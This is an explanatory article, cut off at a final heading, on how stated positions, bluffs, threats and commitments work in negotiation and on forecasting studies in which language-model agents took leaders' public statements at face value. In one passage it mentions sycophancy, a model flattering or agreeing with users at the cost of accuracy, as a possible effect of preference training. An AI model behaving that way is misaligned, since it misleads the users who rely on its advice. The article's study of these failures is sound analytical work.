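# How language models read stated positions and strategic signals in negotiation

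## What a stated position does in a negotiation

In a negotiation, parties who want different things look for terms that each prefers to no deal. Much of negotiation is talk about what the parties will and will not accept. A landlord names the lowest rent she can take, a union president announces a strike, or a government breaks off contact with another. Each of these is a *stated position*, which is what a party says it wants, will accept or will do. The statement may accurately describe the speaker's plans. It is *posturing* when the speaker makes it stronger than those plans to gain leverage.

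People now give language models stated positions and ask them to bargain, advise on bargaining, or forecast how other people's disputes will end. There is some evidence that the models take these positions too literally. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert human forecasters examined the strategic reasoning of leading AI systems and found that the main failures were in assessing the incentives of political and business leaders, judging whether those leaders would follow through on stated plans, and modelling how institutions work. It is harder to tell whether these failures amount to a general habit of believing people.

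### The rent on a flat

Suppose Marta has a flat to let and Jonas wants to rent it for a year. She asks for 950 a month, he offers 800, and she replies, "I cannot go below 900."

All three figures are stated positions, and none of them has to be the rent at which Marta or Jonas would walk away. That rent depends on what each would do without the other. A letting agency will take Marta's flat for the year at a guaranteed 770 a month. Jonas can have an equally good flat across town for 850, but he would need a bus pass at 70. These are their *outside options*, and each one fixes a *reservation price*, the worst price a party would accept: 770 for Marta and 920 for Jonas. Any rent between the two leaves both better off than no deal, and this range, here 150 wide, is the *zone of possible agreement*. Rowe points out in *More Terms in Negotiation*, an MIT teaching handout, that the distance between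 two reservation prices can be negative, and that there will then be no settlement unless one of them moves. If the agency guaranteed Marta 940, the distance would be minus 20, and there would be no zone of possible agreement.

Negotiation teachers usually call the outside option a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, complains that people treat it as a last resort, fixed in advance and independent of the other side. Saying no often leads to more bargaining with the same person, and alternatives get better or worse while the talks go on. So a reservation price can change during a negotiation. If the agency raises its guarantee on Thursday, Marta's "I cannot go below 900" could be false on Monday and true on Friday.

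A party takes a position because of its *interests*, the needs and worries behind it. Roger Fisher and William Ury made the distinction between positions and interests famous, and the study guide LitCharts' *Getting to Yes* quotes their example of a house sale. One man insists on $300,000 because he has to pay off a mortgage and find a deposit, while the other refuses to go above $250,000 because that is what he told his family. Marta might have a mortgage payment due every month and dread the flat standing empty. In that case a two-year lease at 860 could suit her better than one year at 900, though nobody would guess that from the number she gave.

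Marta would accept a rent as low as 770 rather than lose the deal, and Jonas would pay as much as 920. At any rent in between, at least one of them could still give way. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) considers the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. He argues that it ends when one person makes the last concession because he expects the other not to. Marta's sentence is an attempt to create that expectation in Jonas. This is its *strategic role*, meaning what the speaker wants the statement to achieve, as opposed to the information in it.

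A stated position can change how much someone pays. If Jonas believes that Marta's limit is 900, he will pay it, since 900 is less than 920. If he suspected that her limit was 770, he might hold out for 845, the midpoint between 770 and 920. The difference is 55 a month, or 660 over the year.

### What "I cannot go below 900" can mean

The sentence could be a true report. If the agency guaranteed 900 instead of 770, Marta would have told Jonas her reservation price.

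It could be a bluff. The guarantee is 770, Marta knows it, and she says 900 anyway.

Marta's stated position could also be a *commitment*, a step that penalizes backing down or makes it impossible. Suppose the agency still guarantees her 770 a month, but before the meeting she signed a contract to pay her brother 2,000 if she lets the flat to a private tenant for less than 900. At 899 a month she would collect 10,788 over the year and keep 8,788 after paying him, while the agency would pay her 9,240. She will now refuse 899, and if Jonas has seen the contract and her brother will not release her from it, Jonas has no reason to offer that amount. Schelling gives the example of a house buyer who does much the same with a bet. In his account, a bargainer who can bind himself creates a reservation price instead of just asserting one, as an ordinary bargainer does.

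The words are identical in all three cases, so Jonas can only tell them apart by knowing something about agencies, brothers or Marta. Sometimes even the speaker could not say which case it is. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay twenty, and whose seller knows it, but who declares himself firmly resolved to stop at sixteen. If the seller gives in, it is unclear whether he was fooled, because the buyer himself may not have known what he would have done if the seller had refused.

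Negotiators also make several other kinds of statement, and Marta could use all of them in one afternoon. *Credible Commitments*, a text on deterrence, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the opponent goes along with them.

| Kind of statement | What Marta might say | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
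| Bluff | "I cannot go below 900," when she could | A claim about her limit or intention that she knows to be false |
| Threat | "If you keep haggling, the agency gets the flat." | A cost for Jonas if he does not comply |
| Promise | "Sign at 900 and I will repaint the kitchen." | A benefit for Jonas if he does |
| Final offer | "900 is my last word." | A claim that no further concession will come |
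| Ultimatum | "900 by six o'clock, or the agency gets the flat." | A final offer with a deadline and a threat attached |
| Hedge | "900 is my last word, but ring me on Friday." | A qualification that leaves her room to retreat |

The categories overlap, and any of the first five except the bluff can be sincere or insincere. Threats deserve particular suspicion. If Jonas has already offered 880, giving the flat to the agency would cost Marta 110 a month. Schelling pointed out that someone who makes this type of threat has no incentive to carry it out at any point and gains only from making it.

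A plain "no" is just as ambiguous. Sebenius distinguishes the "final no" from two other kinds. A "tactical no" turns down an offer in the hope of a better one. In a "no to re-set", a party breaks off talks to improve its alternatives or worsen the other side's, but means to come back. Marta might break off this way to get a quote from another agency.

Even a sincere statement does not determine what will happen. Writing about war in *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the moment came. Marta may mean what she says on Monday and still take 850 after three weeks with an empty flat. Whether she is honest is therefore a different question from what rent she will end up with.

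### Three jobs for a language model

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers turn it into a *chat model*, the kind people talk to, by training it further on example conversations and on human preferences. People compare alternative answers to the same request, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. This further training accounts for much of a chat model's helpful manner, and it may contribute to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the answer less accurate.

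An *agent* is a model connected to tools and run through many steps, so it can search for documents, read them, send messages or make purchases. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this record is called a *reasoning trace*. Traces are useful evidence because a researcher can look up which quotation a forecast seems to rest on, but they are not proof. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a coherent trace does not guarantee faithful reasoning, since agents can reach conclusions that their earlier steps do not support.

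Such a system could meet Marta's sentence in three ways.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) notes that companies increasingly deploy language models as economic agents in marketplaces, auctions and bidding. When a model negotiates for someone, that person is its *principal* and the other party is its *counterpart*. If Jonas sends an agent to deal with Marta and the agent takes 900 as her limit, Jonas overpays by 660 a year on the figures above. He could also lose the flat. If Marta had said "nothing under 950", an agent that believed her would have compared 950 with Jonas's limit of 920, concluded that no deal was possible and left, even though their real limits left 150 of room for a deal.

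A chat model could advise Jonas, who describes the conversation to it and asks what to offer. The model has only his account of Marta, but Jonas has met her and can reject bad advice. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, suggests in *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* that the user have the chatbot list what everybody involved is trying to accomplish, so that the user can supply a motive it has missed. That helps a user who knows better than the model, but a first-time tenant may not know better. An adviser also has to assess the user's own stated position. If Jonas types that he will never pay more than 850, he is wrong about himself, and a model that takes him at his word will tell him to turn down 880, which he ought to accept.

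A language model could also predict what outside parties will do, when it has no stake in the matter and nobody to bargain with. FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes a real case. In 2025 a Nigerian union of university staff called a two-week warning strike, and its president told reporters that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". FutureSearch had Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, estimate the chance of a full nationwide strike by the end of December. The model listed the quotation as its first piece of evidence and estimated 72%. It had also found a hedge from the same press conference, "we will meet after the expiration to decide when to begin", but gave it no weight. A week later the union suspended the warning strike, and in December it signed an agreement with the government.

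The damage in that case is a bad probability, which hurts nobody until somebody relies on it. But a forecaster cannot test what it reads. Jonas's agent can offer 850 and see what Marta does, while the model reading about the Nigerian union could only read more. Because of these differences, a weakness in one job does not necessarily carry over to the others, and FutureSearch says it does not know whether the gullibility it found in forecasting also occurs in everyday chatbot use.

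### When taking someone at their word is a mistake

A *face-value reading* treats a stated position as a reliable report of the speaker's limit or intention, without allowing for its strategic role. Such a reading can be correct. If the agency really had guaranteed Marta 900, Jonas would have been right to believe her. It is an error when the listener had grounds, at the time, to discount the statement because the speaker stood to gain from being believed, had reversed herself before, or left herself a way out in the next sentence. The outcome is weak evidence of whether the listener had such grounds. FutureSearch audited 130 of its Opus 4.6 agent's worst-scoring forecasts, and it is easy to find statements that someone should have doubted when looking only at bad forecasts. The Nigerian case is persuasive because the model had access to the hedge before the outcome.

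How a listener reads a stated position sometimes depends on convention. American lawyers may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. But under the official comment on that rule, which PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* sets out for practitioners, negotiators ordinarily do not treat statements about what settlement a party would accept as statements of material fact. According to an American Bar Association ethics opinion described in ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game*, parties also commonly exaggerate their strengths and play down their weaknesses, which is known as "posturing" or "puffing". Lawyers therefore expect some exaggeration when another lawyer says "my client will not take less than 900". They do not expect it in "An agency has guaranteed my client 900", because that is a claim of fact, and a lawyer who knew it was false would break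 the rule by making it.

Disbelieving all stated positions is no better than believing them all. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) reviews the 100 worst errors by a model that forecast whether takeovers would go through. In one, the model gave a probability of 0.75 to a deal that failed, and its prompt did not include the target board's public rejection of the proposal. Boards sometimes reject a bid to get a higher one, but a forecaster that ignored all such rejections would have discarded the fact it most needed here. In another example, from *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), models without search gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.83 that the Bank of Korea would leave its interest rate unchanged at its July meeting, extrapolating from a long run of such decisions. Search corrected them by turning up a split vote, accelerating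 inflation and the governor's guidance. It is hard to say how much the guidance contributed, since it was one of three items, but a reader who dismissed it as talk would have been worse off.

A good listener therefore needs *discrimination*, the ability to tell posturing from sincere statements. A model that always answered "bluff" would be right when Marta's limit is 770 but wrong when it is 900.

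One also can't infer a listener's beliefs from the price alone. Suppose Jonas is considering a counteroffer of 850, which Marta will accept if she is bluffing but which will lose him the flat if she is not. He gains 50 a month if she is bluffing and loses 20 if she isn't, the gap between 900 and his limit of 920. If *p* is the probability that she is telling the truth, the counteroffer is worth making when 50(1 − *p*) is greater than 20*p*, or when *p* is below about 71%. So he should haggle even if he thinks she is probably honest. If his only alternative were a flat at 1,100, the possible loss would rise to 200 and the threshold would fall to 20%, so he should pay the 900 even if he were three-quarters sure that she was bluffing.

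A model might pay Marta 900 for any of several reasons. It may have interpreted her words literally and missed their purpose. It may have treated her as honest because nothing suggested otherwise, or failed to account for what she stood to gain. Training on human preferences may have made it too agreeable to push back. Or it may have interpreted her correctly but failed to use that interpretation when deciding what to pay.

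## When a listener should believe a claim, a threat or a final offer

A statement should change a listener's beliefs only to the extent that a speaker is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Nearly every union that is about to strike sounds determined, but so do many that are not, and the listener has to estimate how many.

Suppose a university puts the chance of a staff strike this term at 40%, and the union's president then tells reporters that there is "no going back". Unions that will strike say this 90% of the time, and unions that will not strike say it 70% of the time. In 100 such disputes, 36 of the 40 unions that strike will have said it, along with 42 of the 60 that do not strike. So 36 of the 78 unions that say it go on to strike, and the university should raise its estimate from 40% to 46%.

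Now suppose that only 20% of the unions that will not strike would say such a thing, which is 12 unions instead of 42. Then 48 unions say it, 36 of which will strike, so the estimate should rise to 75%. The president uses the same words in both cases, and a listener who takes them at face value treats the first case as if it were the second. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 72% for the Nigerian university strike is close to 75%, although its starting estimate is unknown.

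Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{strike} \mid \text{words})}{P(\text{no strike} \mid \text{words})} = \frac{P(\text{strike})}{P(\text{no strike})} \times \frac{P(\text{words} \mid \text{strike})}{P(\text{words} \mid \text{no strike})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, in the first case and 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, in the second. If the ratio is 1, the listener's belief should not change, however forceful the words.

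When almost everyone talks tough, mild language is more informative than tough language. In the first case, if the president did *not* say "no going back", the union would belong to a group of 22, only 4 of which will strike, so the university should lower its estimate of the chance of a strike to 18%.

All these percentages are invented. Economists and political scientists have worked out what makes the ratio large or small in practice, starting with statements that a speaker loses nothing by making.

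### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that binds nobody. The classic analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Their interests are similar but not identical. In equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

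For example, a car repair may take anywhere from 0 to 10 hours, with every figure equally likely, and only the mechanic knows how many it needs. The owner wants to authorize exactly that many hours, and the mechanic wants one more. If the owner believed precise figures, the mechanic would add an hour. The owner would learn to subtract it, the mechanic would then add two, and the figures would soon be useless.

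The mechanic can still be believed if his report is less precise. Suppose he says only "small job" for under 3 hours of work or "big job" for 3 to 10 hours. The owner authorizes the average of the range, 1.5 hours or 6.5. A mechanic with exactly 3 hours of work wants 1 extra hour, for a total of 4, which is halfway between the two averages, so he has no reason to prefer either answer. With less work he is better off saying "small", and with more he is better off saying "big". If he wanted 2.5 extra hours or more, even this report would not be believable, and the owner should ignore it. Crawford and Sobel found that, in this sense, talk is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

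By this standard, a listener seems to have no reason to believe claims made while bargaining over a price. Marta wants more rent from Jonas whether her real limit is 770 or 900. If saying "I cannot go below 900" reliably raised his offer, she would say it in either case, and the ratio would be 1.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, showed how cheap talk can be informative. Their result depends on talk affecting whether serious negotiation happens at all. A seller who sounds keen gets a worse price but is less likely to lose the buyer before they start. Sellers who badly need a deal will accept the worse price to keep the buyer and others will not, so the buyer can tell them apart by what they say.

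There is good field evidence that a listener can learn from a claim anyone could make, provided that only some speakers gain by making it. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studied millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Suppose a round price brings a 60% chance of selling at 90, and a precise price a 50% chance of selling at 100. A seller to whom the item is worth 20 gains 42 on average from the round price and 40 from the precise one. If the item is worth 60 to her, she gains 18 from the round price and 20 from the precise one. Any seller can type a round price, but only the one more eager to sell is better off doing so. Similarly, a buyer should give more weight to "I'd like this settled by Friday", which mainly helps a seller in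 a hurry, than to "I cannot go below 900", which any seller would like the buyer to believe.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, apply two tests to a statement of intention. The speaker should want to do what she says once the listener believes her, and she should want him to believe it only if it is true. A friend who says "I'll wait at the north entrance" passes both, since she gains nothing by sending you to the wrong door. The union president fails the second because she would like the university to expect a strike whether or not one is coming.

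A threat can still be informative when nothing holds the speaker to it, if making it is risky. Diplomats often have no public to hold them to the threats they make in private. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that these threats convey information because changing how others see a state's intentions is dangerous, and states take that risk only when they are resolved enough. A union runs a similar risk if its threat prompts the university to arrange cover for the exams. In Trager's model, some resolved states keep quiet, which leads to some of the wars. So mild language is less reassuring when giving a warning would hurt the speaker.

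### Costly signals and audiences

A *costly signal* is an act or statement that would be more expensive for someone who did not mean it. An act that is equally expensive for everyone does not show who means it. This condition comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers cannot observe how productive an applicant is. In a simple version of the model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level and 1 to everyone else.

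If the bar is 1.5, a less productive worker who reaches it earns 2 and spends 1.5, keeping 0.5, so he does better to stay out of school and earn 1. A more productive worker spends 0.75 and keeps 1.25. Employers can therefore identify the more productive workers by their diplomas, even if those workers learned nothing in school. Any bar between 1 and 2 would separate the two groups. Below 1, both groups would clear the bar and employers would learn nothing from the diploma.

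A union's strike fund works in much the same way. Building the fund ties up members' money, which goes to strike pay if the union strikes but was tied up for no purpose if the union was bluffing. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek calls costs that the signaller can later partly recover "reducible costs". In his experiments, other kinds of costly signal improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

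States have two well-known ways to make their signals credible, which Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it mobilizes troops, because it can't recover the money whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it creates a penalty, usually imposed by its own public, that it will suffer only if it fails to follow through. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

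The public penalty is called *audience costs*. In Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, these costs grow as a public confrontation goes on. Suppose a strike would leave the union president 5 worse off than accepting the university's latest offer. She will retreat from a private warning if that would leave her only 1 worse off, but if retreating after two weeks of rallies would leave her 8 worse off, she will strike, almost regardless of her temperament. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and that democracies should therefore be able to signal their intentions more credibly.

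*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both kinds of signal affected how resolved the politicians thought a leader was, and the public responded to both as well. These results are evidence of how people interpret signals, but they don't show whether the signals are accurate. The record of real threats, discussed below, gives less support to the argument about democracies.

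### Commitment

A commitment, such as Marta's contract with her brother, goes further than a signal because it changes what the speaker will later want to do. In Schelling's example from wage talks, a union intends to insist on $2 and expects management to counter with $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that management can afford $2, and even that any negotiator who brings back much less is incompetent. The officials then could not accept $1.60 even if they wanted to, because they would lose their posts or their control of the members.

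A commitment works only if the other side knows about it and it is hard to undo, as with Marta's contract. The bet made by Schelling's house buyer may be easy to undo, because the seller may be able to pay the other party to the bet a modest sum to call it off. If the speaker has staked her reputation, outsiders must be able to see both the original demand and the final settlement. A union's commitment to a wage rise is weaker if it can swap part of the rise for benefits that nobody can convert into a wage, because this leaves it a way to back down.

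Marta's "900 is my last word" meets none of these conditions. Only Jonas hears it, and nobody else will find out if she accepts 860. He would have more reason to believe her if she were letting forty flats in the same building and the other tenants compared rents.

Commitments can also go wrong. If the university's governors have publicly sworn never to pay $2, both sides are stuck, and there may be a strike that neither wanted.

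### Reading the features of a statement

A listener rarely knows how often unions that will strike say "no going back", or how often unions that won't strike say it. But some features of a statement and the situation around it should be more common among unions that will strike.

| Feature | Raises the ratio | Leaves it near 1 or lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The union has saved for months of strike pay | It has issued a press release |
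| Audience | The president makes her vow to the members who elect her | She makes it in a private meeting |
| Reversibility | Only a new vote of the members can call off the strike | The president can call it off herself |
| Record | The union struck the last two times it said it would | It has suspended most of its past threats |
| Hedges | "We walk out on 3 November." | "We will meet to decide when to begin." |
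| Deadline | The date is near and the union has begun to prepare | "Soon" |
| Continuing talks | The sides have stopped meeting | The next session is on Thursday |

None of these is decisive. Sebenius's "no to re-set", for instance, is a walkout by a party that intends to return, so having no further meetings scheduled can also be a tactic.

A hedge can cancel the effect of the statement it accompanies. In the first case, the university should have put the chance of a strike at 46%. Suppose that among unions that say "no going back", 30% of those that will strike add that they have yet to pick a date, and 60% of those that will not strike add the same, so the hedge has a ratio of one half. Of the 36 unions about to strike, 10.8 on average would hedge, as would 25.2 of the 42 others. The estimate falls to 30%, which is lower than it was before the president spoke.

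Multiplying in a new ratio for every item on the list is correct only if each item adds information beyond the previous ones. A rally, a vow from the platform and twenty newspaper reports of the vow may all come from one afternoon's work by the union's press office.

### How often real threats come true

The university needs a basis for its original 40%, and past threats are the obvious one. Two large datasets cover threats between states.

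Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo in some material way, and threatened military force if it refused. The dataset excludes warnings meant to preserve the status quo and threats between states already at war. It includes threats that look insincere in hindsight, since their insincerity may not have been obvious at the time. The target complied in full in 87 episodes, a success rate of 41.4%. The article does not report the follow-through rate, which is how often challengers attacked the targets that refused.

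In Sechser's data, 50.0% of threats succeeded when the challenger mobilized troops or made some other show of force, against 12.5% when it did not. This fits the theory of costly signals, although states may also mobilize mainly in the disputes they care about most, and the comparison does not adjust for that. Threats by democracies succeeded 40.0% of the time and threats by other states 42.1%, a negligible difference. Even if democratic leaders do commit themselves more firmly when they make threats, their targets do not seem to have been more likely to yield. However, the replication data for *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* use a democracy score to measure public commitment, and the accompanying analysis found that higher audience costs made threats more effective relative to imposed sanctions.

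Data on economic sanctions come closer to showing how often threats are carried out. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, list 1,412 cases in which states threatened or imposed sanctions to change another country's policies. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases, or 60%, and only threatened them in the other 567. But 60% overstates how often senders carried out their threats, because it includes sanctions imposed without a prior threat. Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database*, a lecture summary of the project, reports that almost half of threats never led to sanctions.

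Morgan and colleagues count draft laws and any declaration that sanctions are possible as threats, so many of their threats are weaker than "no going back". They treat a threat as over if they find no further mention of sanctions for a year.

A threat that works need not be carried out. In 262 of the sanctions cases, the target gave in or negotiated a settlement at the threat stage. If "almost half" is rounded up to half, 567 threats led to sanctions and 567 did not. Excluding those 262 cases, sanctions followed 567 of the remaining 872 threats, or roughly 65%. The 50% figure is the right one for forecasting whether sanctions will happen, but a government deciding whether to refuse needs a figure closer to 65%.

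Even 65% may mislead that government, because targets choose which threats to defy. Morgan and Bapat use a game-theoretic model to argue that sanctions that would work typically succeed as threats and are never imposed. In an invented example, 100 unions threaten to strike, and 60 of them really would if the employer refused. Employers can tell fairly well which unions are bluffing, so they give in to 45 of those 60 but only 10 of the 40 bluffers. They refuse the other 45 unions, and 15 of those strike. An observer would see strikes follow 15% of all threats and 33% of defied threats, although 60% of all the threats were sincere.

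A sincere threat to strike may be poor evidence that a strike will happen if the employer is likely to believe the threat and pay. So a low follow-through rate does not show that most threats are bluffs.

Follow-through rates are harder to estimate for labour disputes, because official strike statistics generally count stoppages and not the threats that came to nothing. Formal strike notices would be easier to count than speeches, but they can be weak evidence of a strike where the law requires them. Under the US National Labor Relations Act, a union must give a hospital at least ten days' written notice before striking, so any union that might strike has reason to send one. The absence of a notice is still strong evidence that there will be no strike next week. The 40% in the example should be read as an assumption, and a forecaster would do better to start from the same union's past disputes.

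### Believing people as a rule

One could object that all this is too suspicious, and that believing people may be a good rule. Audiences remember public statements, and most people dislike lying even when they would get away with it. Checking every statement for motives also takes effort, and Jonas can lose the flat by doubting a landlord who was telling the truth.

This objection has some theoretical support. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) adds a cost of lying to a model like Crawford and Sobel's. Senders then inflate their claims, and a listener who knows this can correct for it over much of the range, but not near the top, where different senders all use the strongest message available. "No going back" is about as strong as a union's language gets, so a union that is reluctant to strike but exaggerating and one that is determined to strike would both be likely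 to use it.

The objection is a claim about the likelihood ratio, namely that few unions would say "no going back" without meaning to strike. If 90% of striking unions say it, as assumed above, and the university initially puts the chance of a strike at 40%, hearing it should make the university 90% sure only if no more than one in fifteen of the unions that will not strike would also say it. If the university starts at 80%, up to two in five could. Believing people is therefore a reasonable rule for announcements of a kind that usually come true, such as the date of a shareholders' meeting, but a bad rule for threats, where the initial probability is lower and the speaker has more to gain.

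The rule also changes what people say. If the university settled every time it heard "no going back", unions with no intention of striking would learn to say it. Once all of them did, the statement would come from 36 unions that will strike and 60 that will not, and the university should lower its estimate of a strike to 37.5%. An outside forecaster gives the union no such incentive, since the union is not talking to the forecaster. But the forecaster reads the same press release as the university, and if the university has been giving in for years, the union may be bluffing.

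## Forecasting evidence: public positions read as commitments

Forecasting is a convenient place to look for language models taking public positions at face value, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch make the most direct claim that models take these positions too literally in their forecasting study.

### A test with known answers

The study uses FutureSearch's Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a collection of 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025 about events over the following two and a half months. While the answers were still unknown, FutureSearch saved roughly 10,000 web pages for each question. An agent that takes the test later can search only those pages, so it cannot look up what happened. Most of the questions concern regulation, politics, diplomacy and economics, and FutureSearch reports that the answer was Yes for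 27.3% of them.

Liptay and colleagues tested agents built on four leading models of early 2026. They prompted the agents to research the question, write a brief rationale and give a probability. The prompt included no advice about motives or bluffing, so any scepticism had to come from the model.

They graded the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

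$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Because the error is squared, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has a 30% chance, she expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 if she says 30%, and 0.25 if she says 10% or 50%.

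The agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.131 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.143, GPT-5.4 scored 0.151 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.165. A forecaster who answered 27.3% every time would have scored about 0.198. The Claude agent, whose mistakes Liptay and colleagues went on to examine, was therefore a fairly good forecaster.

### What the experts found

Liptay and colleagues built a stronger forecaster to find out which mistakes were avoidable. Among other improvements, it averages several runs, takes forecasts on related questions as input and corrects for known biases. On the 1,367 questions that both systems answered, the stronger forecaster scored 0.119 and the Opus agent scored 0.130.

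Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. These were roughly the worst 5% by score, plus the roughly 5% that were furthest behind the stronger forecaster. The team also ran the agent a second time and kept only the cases where both runs made the same error.

The experts considered most of these forecasts to be of high quality, even among the 130 they reviewed. They found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24, of five kinds. The agent misjudged whether leaders would follow through on a stated position, misunderstood what those leaders stood to gain, considered only the most extreme version of an outcome, trusted a historical pattern after its cause no longer existed, or reached a good forecast and then replaced it with a more cautious one.

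Liptay and colleagues do not give the number of errors of each kind, so readers cannot check their ranking of the main failures. FutureSearch's later blog posts offer three or four examples of each kind, which does not show that misjudged follow-through is the most common. The 24 errors amount to 1.7% of the 1,417 questions, which is a minimum because nobody reviewed the other forecasts.

### The Nigerian strike, step by step

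The Nigerian university strike is the study's main example of a misjudged stated position. The question was whether the union would declare a nationwide strike that began between 15 October and 31 December and lasted at least seven days. The two-week warning strike had started on 13 October, so it did not count. Liptay and colleagues published the agent's searches and notes in full, so readers can trace where the 72% came from.

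After a few searches, the agent mistakenly inferred that the answer was Yes because the warning strike had already lasted seven days. Two steps later, it took account of the start date and began looking for signs of a new strike.

The agent then read a report of the press conference. It noted that the union would meet again after the two weeks, and that the president's "no going back" applied only if the union began a next phase. It already knew that the union had reported progress on five of its seven demands, but had also read that many branches had voted to continue the strike and that the union's executive council would meet on 21 October to decide what to do.

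In its final answer, the agent listed the planned escalation first in its evidence: an ultimatum, a warning strike, then an indefinite strike. It attached the president's quotation to this sequence but left out the "if" and the union's plan to meet again. It mentioned the progress in the talks but gave it little weight, and estimated 72%. The second run gave 75%.

The council suspended the warning strike on 22 October and gave the government a month. In November the union denied rumours of an indefinite strike. The December agreement included a 40% pay rise.

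The stronger forecaster had given 30%. Its stated reasons included the progress in the talks and the union's habit of giving the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. A separate four-week ultimatum from the national labour federation let the union wait without appearing to back down, and Nigerian universities traditionally close for Christmas.

The penalty was 0.72², or about 0.52, for the Opus agent and 0.30², or 0.09, for the stronger forecaster. That difference is large for one question, but the stronger forecaster's total lead across 1,367 questions is about 35 times as large.

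Events with a 72% chance fail to happen more than a quarter of the time, so criticism of the agent has to rest on its reasoning. Liptay and colleagues say the agent mistook bargaining leverage for a commitment when it interpreted the rhetoric. That description is fair, but it has two complications.

The president never said there would be a strike. He described what the next phase would be like if it came, and said that the union would meet to decide when to begin. Someone who believed every word could still have concluded that the decision was open. The agent's mistake was partly that it left out of its answer a condition it had recorded in its notes, which is a different error from trusting the speaker too much.

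The agent also supported its 72% with the union's track record, which it wrote "strongly favors escalation" because warning strikes had led to indefinite ones in most recent cycles. It mentioned a strike of about eight months in 2022. This is a reasonable argument from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, and the agent might have reached a similar number without seeing the quotation. Running the agent again with the quotation deleted would help to settle this, but FutureSearch has not reported such a run.

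### Venezuela and Lebanon

FutureSearch gives two more examples in its post on gullibility. On 6 October 2025 Donald Trump cut off diplomatic outreach to Venezuela and told his envoy, Richard Grenell, to stop all engagement. The question was whether either government would confirm direct contact between the two by the end of December. The Opus agent put the probability at 10%, on the grounds that a Yes "would require a dramatic reversal of Trump's explicit October 6 decision". On 21 November Trump phoned Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and both men later confirmed the call. The forecast's penalty was 0.81.

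This is the best published example of a face-value reading. The agent had cited Trump's history of abrupt reversals, an obvious reason to discount the announcement, but still relied on it. It also seems to have overestimated what a Yes required. By FutureSearch's account, Trump used the call to deliver a 15-minute ultimatum. A hostile phone call was enough for a Yes, and a president can break off talks and still make such a call without changing his policy much.

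The other question was whether Israel and Lebanon would publicly announce the start of direct bilateral negotiations by 31 December. The speaker of Lebanon's parliament had just said that an American-led initiative had "collapsed" after Israel rejected it, and the agent put the probability at 3%. Yet its rationale cited an article about an American envoy pushing Lebanon towards direct talks. Israeli and Lebanese officers were already meeting under the auspices of the UN peacekeeping force, and on 3 December the two sides added civilians to those meetings. The agent's penalty was 0.94, nearly the maximum.

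FutureSearch considers the "collapsed" declaration a negotiating tactic, and it may well have been. But the speaker was describing the state of the talks and made no promise about what Lebanon would do next, so this is a weaker example of a stated position than Trump's order. Another FutureSearch post, *Agents sometimes catastrophize*, uses the same question to illustrate the habit of considering only the most extreme version of an outcome. Both diagnoses are plausible. The agent could have reached 3% without believing the speaker if it was picturing a formal peace conference, when the question required only civilians to take part in existing talks.

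### Believing people or expecting more of the same

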